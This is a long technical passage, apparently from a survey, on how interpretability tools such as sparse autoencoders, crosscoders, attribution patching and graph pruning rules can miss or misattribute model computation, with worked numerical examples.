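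Setting L0 too high also produced mixed features but left many others correct, whereas setting it too low affected every feature. In tests of Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained with a range of L0s, small sets of features identified known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. At 750, some features seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, so a single setting may not suit them all. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0s, perhaps because each JumpReLU feature has its own threshold.

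The artificial data assumes that concepts are directions that add up, which may not hold in a real model. Shi and colleagues also note that a model may itself merge concepts that usually occur together. A dictionary with a merged feature then describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the list of concepts in the data. The results on Gemma make it likely that low settings do some harm, but they can't show how much of the mixing comes from the dictionary.

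### Differences created by the penalty

A crosscoder is a dictionary of features shared by two models, often a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat. Each feature has one activation value and two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost no length, fine-tuning appears to have introduced the feature. Such features are an obvious place to look for new behaviour.

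Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that many of the differences crosscoders show between base and chat models aren't real. The L1 penalty on a crosscoder feature is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder directions, and this penalty can create false differences.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. The penalty applies to the feature's strength in each model separately, so the earlier calculation holds for each. If a concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model, a crosscoder with *λ* = 0.1 records 1.95 and zero. The concept seems to exist only in the chat model, and its weak presence in the base model becomes part of the error.

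Latent Decoupling can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. The sparsity penalty on a shared feature is its activation times the sum of its decoder vector lengths in the two models. Two separate features, one for each model, incur the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared one. TopK-style methods count active features instead, so they favour one shared feature over two separate ones.

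To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each apparently chat-only feature best helps explain the base model's activations, then divided this by the amount that best explains the chat model's. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it. The test reveals Complete Shrinkage when applied to the base model's reconstruction error, and Latent Decoupling when applied to its reconstruction.

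Two crosscoders were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with about 100 active features per token. The one with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed a test of whether they were specific to the chat model. The other, which used BatchTopK, produced fewer chat-only features, but most were genuine. These included features for refusing requests, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own feelings.

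An intervention supported this. The team added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. They ranked features by how much longer their chat direction was than their base direction. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom.

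Changing the penalty made the list of differences more trustworthy without making the crosscoder more complete. Using all their features, both versions closed 78% of the gap on the first few tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did, so much of what chat training changed was still in the error, which nobody could interpret.

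### What the reconstruction error contains

The error is partly predictable from the original activation, so it matters more than random noise would. Engels and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the error from the activation in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When a dictionary lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's direction, scaled by its strength, and a linear formula can often recover some of that from the activation. The formula accounted for 15 to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A separate formula for the error's squared length accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation in that length.

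They used these results to split the error into three parts. Nonlinear error is the part the linear formula can't predict. The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow. They attribute the portion that would disappear to absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn, and call the rest linear error. If current trends continue, linear error would remain even in a very large dictionary.

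The nonlinear part of the error is more worrying. In the middle layers they studied most closely, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. Choosing the active features with a better search procedure reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The model still uses both parts, since restoring either one improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

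The team fitted a curve to one layer of Gemma 2 9B. According to the fit, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 features to a million would lower the unexplained variance from about 31% to 22%, and no number of features would bring it below 18.6%. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation beyond any dictionary they measured. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the losses are systematic.

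The following year, O'Neill and colleagues found support for the idea that absent features make up much of the predictable error. They trained SAEs only on medical text, about 50 million tokens of exam questions and research summaries. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict with a linear formula, as expected if the medical SAEs had learned features that a general dictionary lacks. Their features had labels such as "infectious mononucleosis", while the labels for medically relevant Gemma Scope features included "the term 'often'". However, a dictionary trained this way has little room for anything outside medicine.

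Shi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the three-way split. A linear formula can predict part of the error even if that part doesn't consist of interpretable features, and the part it can't predict need not be inherently nonlinear. They list several possible sources of error, including curved representations and a dense component that is active on most inputs, which any sparsity rule discourages. The number circles that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama are an example of a curved representation, and a dictionary of single directions may need many features to cover such a circle. There is good evidence that the error has structure and affects behaviour, but nobody has established how much of it a better dictionary could recover.

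### Features that never fire

Some features stop activating during training and never recover. While a feature is inactive, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary training signal doesn't change it. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary from Anthropic with 34 million features had only 12 million live ones, and that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died in their own tests. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the SAE's reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

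*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many of these deaths to a few dimensions of the activations that have large values on every input. These dimensions add a constant amount to each feature's pre-activation. If that amount is very negative, the feature can't activate on any input, even before training starts. In many networks, especially in biology and vision, 50 to 95% of features end up unused. Subtracting the average activation first eliminated the problem in every model the researchers tested.

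Dead features make a dictionary smaller than it looks, and the concepts they might have represented end up in the error. But a feature classed as dead may only be rare. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. A feature that activates once in 100 million tokens on average would meet that definition about 90% of the time. Training that recycles such features for more common uses would therefore favour common concepts.

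### Labels from the strongest examples

Once a feature is in the dictionary, researchers often label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and researchers look only at the top 20, the label is based on 0.2% of those tokens.

One chat feature that Minder and colleagues found has an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". A label based on its strongest examples would probably mention questions about the model's own feelings, so readers wouldn't expect the feature to respond to a question about people in general.

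A feature's weak activations can also mean something different from its strong ones. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one of the features they grouped under Michael Jordan was more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. A label based on its top examples would be useless for this prompt. The researchers caught this because they were examining the feature's role in a particular graph. They note that small activations often have mixed meanings, so ignoring them makes labels tidier, but they still affect the model's computation.

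People also find patterns in top examples when there is nothing to find. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others on BERT, an early language model. Annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for the model's own coordinates and in 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. One coordinate received three incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of texts. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature as the label suggests.

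Automatic checks can have the same problem. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored high because it covered every case where the feature was active, and the scoring gave little weight to the many cases where the feature was inactive. A better approach is to sample texts from the whole range of activity, as O'Neill and colleagues did, and to include texts on which the feature is inactive.

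### When the explanation is a silent feature

Attribution graphs list only active features. This keeps them manageable, since a dictionary may have tens of millions of features, but it assumes that inactive features play no part in the explanation. It also hides whether an inactive feature was just below its threshold or far below it.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where the assumption fails. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. The "can't answer" features are active when a question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but inactive when it is about Michael Jordan, so the model answers. Explaining why the model answers, or why it makes something up about a person it doesn't know, requires finding out what kept these features inactive. An ordinary graph can't show this because it leaves out inactive features.

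In the running example's suppressive computation, the suppressor may appear in the graph because of its other effects. But the graph leaves out the −5 edge that brings the inactive part's total to −2, and that edge is the reason the logit is 10 instead of 6.

The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and looking at features active in at least one of the two. In the running example, a second prompt without the suppressor would bring the part's total to 3 and make it active. A researcher could then add the part to the graph for the first prompt and see the edge of −5. This works well when someone already suspects which contrast matters. Otherwise, there is no obvious second prompt to choose, and the method loses some of its main advantage, letting researchers explore without a hypothesis.

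Looking at the weights between features, independently of any prompt, doesn't avoid the difficulty. Because of interference, many pairs of features have large weights between them but are never active together, so the weights have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by adjusting each weight for how often the two features occur together:

adjusted weight = weight × average(activity of *s* × activity of *t*) / average(activity of *t*)

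If *s* suppresses *t* so effectively that the two are never active together, the average in the numerator is zero, and so is the adjusted weight. The filter therefore removes the most effective suppressors along with the interference.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest another approach, ablating active features to find silent ones that are "one ablation away" from activating. This needs no second prompt and would reveal the suppressed part in the running example, because removing the suppressor raises the part's total from −2 to 3. But if a second suppressor also contributes −5, the total is −7. Removing either suppressor alone raises it only to −2, so the part stays silent.

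## Importance scores that test one part at a time

Ablating active features one at a time can leave a suppressed part silent, and the scores that decide what to prune usually have the same limitation. To score a part, researchers change its activity alone and measure what happens to the output. Let *M*(*a*) be some measure of the output, such as the chosen token's logit, when the part's activity is *a*. If patching changes the activity by *δ*, its effect is

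Δ = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*)

Each exact measurement takes its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with estimates from one backward pass:

estimated Δ = ∇*M* · *δ*

Here ∇*M* is the gradient, the rate at which *M* changes as the activity starts to move away from *a*. The estimate is exact if *M* changes at a constant rate from *a* to *a* + *δ*, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

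Researchers often use the estimates to shortlist parts, then measure the importance of those parts exactly. Kramár and colleagues point out that this catches parts that scored too high, but misses any that wrongly scored too low to be shortlisted. The errors that remain after checking are therefore mostly omissions.

### Flat curves and opposing effects

Saturation in attention is one cause of omissions. An attention head uses a formula called softmax to turn each position's score into a weight, with all the weights adding up to one. If only one position's score changes, its weight follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* is that score relative to the others. This curve is nearly flat at both ends.

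Suppose a head moves information worth 4 logit units from a position with a score of 8, which gives a weight of 0.9997. On the other prompt the score is −2 and the weight is 0.12, so patching the score lowers the logit by about 3.5. Attribution patching instead uses the slope of the weight with respect to the score, which is about 0.0003 at a score of 8. It multiplies this slope by the score change of −10 and by the 4 logit units, and estimates a loss of 0.013. The head would therefore rank below all hundred weak parts in the running example, even though its effect is larger than that of any part there.

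Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. In a test on Pythia 12B, an open model, this change accounted for most of the improvement in scores for attention parts. Attribution graphs with frozen attention avoid the error more crudely, by excluding effects on the attention weights.

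A part can also score near zero because it affects the output in two opposing ways. It may raise a logit directly, through the residual stream, and lower it indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2, the total is 1, but a gradient estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 9% makes the total almost zero.

Kramár and colleagues looked for this cancellation by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect. The three worst misses that their remedy corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The two high ratios fit the explanation well. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect to cancel, so its low score must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect routes that opposed each other.

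The remedy, GradDrop, recalculates the scores once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer, then averages their absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would reveal the direct effect of 12.2. It needs a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

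AtP*, which combines the two fixes, can still miss parts, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the parts with the highest scores and patch many random subsets of the rest. For each part, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. They then use a statistical test to set an upper limit on the missed effects. For example, they might conclude with 99% confidence that no part outside the top 1,024 has an effect above a certain size. The limit applies to each part's effect on its own, and the method assumes that the effects of parts roughly add up.

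### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the way later layers respond to a change. They write the exact effect as

Δ = ∇*M* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

*H* contains the second derivatives of *M*, which describe how the gradient changes with the activity. Since *M* is measured at the output, *H* depends on every layer between the part and the output.

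A simpler correction would use only the curvature of the part's own activation function. Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole network for MLP neurons in three model families. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Corrections based on local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. This is compatible with the success of the attention fix. Attention scores feed directly into the softmax, so much of their error arises there, whereas a neuron's effect usually passes through many more layers.

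To identify estimates that need correcting, Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score:

*R* = |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2 |∇*M* · *δ*|)

This score is the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate, so a high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. At a score of 1, curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. On Pythia 410M, flagging every part with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40% of all parts, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score worked much better outside the quarter of parts with the smallest effects, so it is probably least reliable for the parts that pruning is most likely to remove.

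The correction adds the curvature term to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. This may not be enough if the change in activity is large, so a second version splits the change into equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at each one. For the saturated attention head, the reliability score of about 5 is a clear warning, but the curve at *s* = 8 is so flat that the curvature term is tiny too, and adding it raises the estimated loss only from 0.013 to 0.08. Using five steps gives 3.8, close to the true 3.5.

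Zhang and Wang tested both versions on several tasks. In the name task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the altered prompt swaps a name. In the factual task, the altered prompt replaces one of the original tokens with a random one. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of effects, for the five parts with the largest exact effects.

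| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia 410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Factual prompts were the hardest, with errors of 32 to 64% across five models even after five steps. Correcting only the flagged parts can save most of the computation. In one test on GPT-2, it achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

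These errors can affect whether a circuit includes a part. One attention head in GPT-2, which detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest exact effect on the name task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would have left it out. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures a small sample of parts exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so shifting every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error improves most of them. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure more of the top-ranked parts.

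A part's error also tends to recur on similar prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, a correction learned from earlier factual prompts cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79%. Measured examples may therefore help on prompts where the curvature formula corrects little of the error, although the two papers used different models and error measures. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate effects for single parts don't imply that a circuit built from those parts will be faithful.

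Zhang and Wang's theory has the same gap. They prove a limit on the total error when researchers correct only the flagged parts, but the proof assumes that they patch each part separately. Patching parts *i* and *j* together adds an interaction term, *δᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢⱼδⱼ*, and the number of these terms grows with the square of the number of parts. Zhang and Wang note that omitting these terms doesn't affect the ranking of single parts, but even a perfectly accurate ranking of single parts is misleading when parts back each other up.

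### Backups that score zero

In the running example's redundant computation, either of two parts can supply the 4, so both get an exact score of zero. Pruning by score discards both, and the output falls by 4.

More accurate scores can make this worse. If the values are 4.1 and 4, the gradient depends only on the larger one, so attribution patching gives that part a score of 4.1 and keeps it. An exact measurement gives it 0.1, because the other part still supplies 4 when the larger one is removed.

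The random-subset test of Kramár and colleagues would detect such a pair only weakly. If each subset includes any given part with probability *p*, a subset that contains one of the pair has an effect of 4 only when it also contains the other. Each part's measured effect therefore averages 4*p*, or 0.04 when *p* is 1%. They treat this kind of deviation as a small bias, since the part's effect on its own is zero. In the running example, each of the two parts would look exactly like another weak part.

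The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the name task to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three name movers reduced the gap between the logits of the two names by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team included eight of these backups in the circuit.

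Checking faithfulness would not have revealed the backups. A smaller circuit without them came at least as close to the full model's logit gap as the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a separate criterion, completeness. Let *F* be the average logit gap, *C* the circuit and *M* now the whole model. A circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

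is small for every subset *K* of the circuit's parts. Suppose a circuit includes only one of the two redundant parts in the running example. If *K* is that part, removing it costs the circuit 4 and the full model nothing, so the score is 4.

The number of subsets doubles with each added part. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways. Ten random subsets gave only small scores, and so did removing each class of heads in turn. A greedy search, which built up *K* one head at a time to maximize the score, found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit gap. These subsets mixed heads from different classes and had no obvious interpretation. A circuit can therefore pass a completeness check on random subsets and still be far from complete.

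Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested importance scores on the eight known backup heads. They measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would get 50%. Ablating heads one at a time got 60%. Gradient-based scores from the intact model got between 58% and 67%, with AtP* the best of them. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant part, in which case no score based only on those three quantities can distinguish them.

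Their own method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. In the running example, a backup's effect would grow from 0 to 4. This method got 94%. Comparing AtP* scores before and after the removal did almost as well, so the intact-model scores failed mainly because they were measured with the name movers still in place, not because they were imprecise.

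The method needs only two runs per candidate, but someone has to specify which parts to remove first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method found the backups no better than guessing. The method is therefore useful for completing a circuit whose main parts are already known. Even then, adding the heads it selected to the incomplete name circuit lowered a measure of incompleteness only from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half of the gap.

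### Patching in both directions

Backups can also show up if researchers reverse the direction of patching. Noising starts with a run on the original prompt and replaces activity with values from an altered prompt. Denoising starts with the altered prompt and restores the original values. Chen and colleagues worked out which inputs to their AND, OR and ADDER gates each method finds when it changes one input at a time:

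| Gate | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs every input | All inputs | None |
| OR: any one input is enough | None | All inputs |
| ADDER: inputs add up | All inputs | All inputs |

Noising one input to an OR gate has no effect because the other input keeps the gate on. Denoising finds both inputs, because both are off in the altered run and restoring either one turns the gate back on. For an AND gate, noising finds both inputs and denoising finds neither.

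The result also depends on the search procedure. A greedy search removes parts one at a time and doesn't restore the ones it rejects. With noising, removing one input to an OR gate doesn't change the output, so the search discards that input. The other input is then essential, so the search keeps whichever input it tests second. Gradient scores are calculated with all the other inputs in place, so they miss both. Most circuit-finding methods use noising, which biases them towards leaving out backups.

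Chen and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small by removing the resulting circuits. Removing circuits found with both methods did more damage than removing equally large circuits found with noising alone, so it left fewer backups behind. The difference was largest for gradient scores. In the name task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates combined different functions.

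Sorting connections into gates is less certain. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, some ADDER connections will appear only on the noising list and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues make the lists equally long, which worked acceptably in their tests but is an assumption. The analysis also assumes that both inputs to an OR gate are active on the original prompt. A dormant backup has little activity to restore, so denoising would probably miss it too.

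### Behaviours with little sign of a backup

Backups may be less common than the name task suggests. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. In three small models, patching 12 selected neurons often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096.

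In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. As with the arithmetic neurons, this is probably because the effects add up until the correct answer loses its lead, rather than because the neurons are redundant. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect that differed clearly from the sum of their separate effects. Separate subsets like these were also more common when the correct answer had a small lead (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a larger one (4 of 13).

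The study provides less evidence about dormant backups because Yavuz picked the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated effects when patched one at a time. A neuron that matters only after others fail therefore had little chance of being selected.

The strongest evidence against backups comes from Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person, as in "The bridge was inspected by the", or a thing such as a storm, as in "The bridge was flooded by the". In four models, they ranked connections with a gradient method that averages over several points between the two prompts, which reduces errors from flat curves. The smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness contained between 1.7% and about 13% of the connections.

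They then deleted each circuit and searched the rest of the model with the same method. The best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.04%. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacement reached 5.6%. Patching those 20 connections in the otherwise intact model also removed nearly all of the behaviour, whereas removing the name movers in GPT-2 had reduced performance by only 5%.

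Punzo and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out distributed redundancy. A backup might need a much larger set of connections, or appear only with a different dataset or a different measure of the behaviour. The result for the 20 connections makes a large, independent backup less likely, since such a backup should have preserved the behaviour however many connections it used. But a backup could still depend on some of those 20. The link from the input to the first MLP ranked near the top, and cutting it would probably disable any backup that needs the same early processing. The patched connections also carried values from the opposite sentence, so a backup would have had to outweigh misleading information as well as replace what was missing.

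## Top-k cuts, influence thresholds and beam search

A tool needs a rule for choosing which parts to keep, and even with perfectly accurate scores, that rule can discard most of a computation that is spread across many parts. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition for circuit-finding methods, therefore treats scoring and selection as separate stages. Four selection rules are common.

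The simplest pruning rule keeps a fixed number of parts, *k*, on every prompt. Another keeps every part whose score exceeds a minimum. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to models that process both images and text, dropping every edge whose attribution has an absolute value below a set constant. A cumulative-share rule keeps the highest-scoring parts until they make up a set fraction of the total score, such as 80%. A beam search traces paths backwards through the model and keeps only the best *N* paths after each step.

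The table shows each rule applied to the running example and to a variant in which 200 weak parts contribute 0.02 each, instead of 100 contributing 0.04 each. Each part acts directly on the output, and the full total is 10 in both cases.

| Rule | Total with 100 weak parts | Total with 200 weak parts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, *k* = 10 | 6.28 | 6.14 |
| Minimum score of 0.03 | 10 | 6 |
| Cumulative share of 80% | 8 | 8 |
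| Beam search, *N* = 10 | 6.28 | 6.14 |

Under a minimum score, dividing the weak effect into smaller pieces can mean losing all of it instead of none, because all the pieces drop below the cutoff at once. The cumulative share recovers 8 either way, but its list grows from 53 parts to 103. The cumulative share limits how much of the score a graph can lose but not the graph's size, and a fixed *k* does the opposite.

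In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found signs of both effects in FLUX.1 schnell, an open text-to-image model. The model processes the prompt and the image in two separate streams, and the team built a graph for one feature at a time. They first dropped contributions smaller than 0.001. Graphs for image features lost about 2.5 times as much to this cutoff as graphs for text features, probably because their contributions are smaller and spread over more positions. A later cut, which kept 80% of the influence, left a median of 310 nodes in graphs for image features and 493 in graphs for text features, where the influence was more evenly spread.

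### Influence summed over every path

The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues uses a cumulative share twice, once for nodes and once for edges. Before ranking the nodes, it has to score those that reach the output only through other nodes.

The algorithm puts all the edges in a matrix, *A*, in which each row lists the edges into one node. It takes their absolute values and divides each row by its sum, so the inputs to each node become shares that add up to 1. Suppose the output receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, so their shares are 75% and 25%. P receives 4 from token X and 2 from Q, so their shares are two-thirds and one-third. Q receives all its input from token Y.

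The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Q has a direct path to the output with a strength of 0.25, and a path through P with a strength of 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. Its influence is the sum of the two, 0.5. Listing every path would be hopeless in a large graph, but matrix multiplication does the same job. The entries of *A*² add up all the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, those of *A*³ all the three-step paths, and so on:

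*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph has no loops, and a single matrix inversion gives the influence of every node on every other. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, the algorithm weights a node's influence on each token by that token's probability. A feature that affects only a token with 1% probability can therefore have an influence of at most 0.01.

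A node's influence is also the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each step, the walk moves to an input with a probability equal to that input's share. In the example, this chance is 0.75 for P and 0.5 for each of Q, X and Y.

Because the algorithm uses absolute values, effects in opposite directions don't cancel. Q lowers the output by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through P, so its net effect is zero, but its influence is 0.5. A gradient score for the whole effect would miss Q, just as it missed the neurons with opposing effects in the tests by Kramár and colleagues.

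The same choice can keep one side of a cancellation in the graph and drop the other. If 50 of the weak parts in the running example add 0.04 and the other 50 subtract 0.04, all 100 have the same influence, so an 80% cut could keep only the positive ones.

### Cuts at 80% and 98%

Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together hold about 80% of the total node influence. They then renormalise the surviving edges and score each one by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges, which together hold about 98% of the total edge score. They call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve important paths while making graphs small enough to interpret.

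A node cut of 80% keeps 80% of the total node influence, which is only roughly a share of the output. Each path adds to the influence of every node along it, so the influences in the small example sum to 2.25 rather than 1.

The two cuts leave about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. If edges were spread evenly among nodes, keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave about 1% of the edges. The second cut would then have to remove four-fifths of those to reach one in 500, while losing only 2% of the remaining edge score. Most surviving nodes must therefore have many very weak edges between them.

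In the running example, the node cut keeps the three strong parts and 50 of the weak ones. Which 50 it keeps depends on how the sorting code breaks ties. The second normalisation then raises each strong part's share from 20% to 25%. The new shares add up to 100%, so anyone who reads only them can't tell that a fifth of the original total is gone. The edge cut removes nothing more, because the published pseudocode keeps every edge that ties with the one at the threshold.

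A small change in the numbers gives a very different graph. Suppose the three strong parts contribute 2.8 each and the hundred weak parts 0.016 each, so the total is still 10. The first two strong parts hold 56% of the influence, and the third brings the running total to 84%. The pseudocode keeps only nodes whose running total is at or below 80%. It therefore drops all the weak parts and the third strong part, even though that part contributes as much as each of the first two. The graph then accounts for 5.6 out of 10.

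Mazur and colleagues avoid this by keeping the node that crosses the threshold, which would bring the total to 8.4 but still cut the weak parts. A cumulative threshold keeps weak parts only if the strong ones' combined share falls below it, however much the weak parts contribute together. Dropping the crossing node matters less in a graph with hundreds of nodes of similar influence, because each holds only a small share.

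Influences can also be ranked across the whole graph or separately within parts of it. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a language model knows, ranks the influences on each target node separately and applies the cumulative threshold to each list. A minor node then keeps its main sources, which might all fall below the cutoff in a single ranking. Mazur and colleagues similarly rank the image and text streams separately. They warn that a single ranking could remove whole groups of layers from one stream even though those layers take part in the computation. Even with separate rankings, a weak part can still be cut if it shares a list with strong ones.

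Ameisen and colleagues tested on 20 prompts whether influence is a sensible basis for pruning. They ablated each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted these changes better than a feature's activity or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Few pairs had low influence but a large effect, so the cut probably doesn't often remove a feature that matters a lot by itself. The tests don't address the hundred weak parts, because each part would correctly show low influence and a small effect when ablated alone.

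### Keeping the best N paths

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a search that never builds the full graph. The search starts from one target feature and calculates how much each earlier feature, attention head and token contributes to it. It keeps the *N* largest contributions as the first paths. For each path, it calculates how much every still earlier part contributes to the target through that path, and keeps the *N* largest. This gives up to *N*² longer paths, and the search keeps the best *N* before taking another step. After a set number of steps, a second algorithm merges the saved paths into one graph and adds up the attributions of nodes and edges that several paths share.

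Adding up paths after pruning underestimates a source whose effect is spread over many of them. Suppose source S acts on the target through 50 intermediate features, each of which passes on 0.04, for a total of 2. Source T acts through one intermediate feature that passes on 1. With *N* = 10, the first step keeps T's intermediate feature and nine of S's. In the finished graph, S's total is at most 0.36 and T's is 1, so T ranks first although S has twice the effect. The search would need to keep 27 paths, 26 of them from S, to rank S above T.

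Influence summed over all paths correctly ranks S above T, with two-thirds against one-third, but the 80% cut can still reverse that ranking in the displayed graph. The influences of all the nodes in this example add up to 2, so the cut keeps 1.6. S, T and T's intermediate feature account for 1.33 of that, which leaves room for only 20 of S's 50 intermediate features, at 0.0133 each. Those 20 pass on 0.8, so S appears to contribute less than T. A researcher would need the influence scores from before pruning to see that S was the larger source.

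When each node has many inputs, a beam search loses a larger share of the paths with each step back from the target. If every node has 100 equal inputs, there are 100 one-step paths, 10,000 two-step paths and a million three-step paths. A beam of ten keeps one in 10, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 of these, respectively. Early layers are furthest from the target, so the search covers diffuse computation worst there.

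The published version also ranks contributions by their signed values, so it keeps negative ones only when there are fewer than *N* others to choose from. The resulting graph mostly shows what raised the target's activity and leaves out what lowered it. It can also miss positive effects. Suppose feature U lowers the target by 1, and feature V lowers U's activity from 4 to 2. Without V, U would lower the target by 2, so V raises the target by 1, and V's whole path has an attribution of 1, as large as T's. But the search can reach V only through U, and it has already discarded U because U's contribution is negative.

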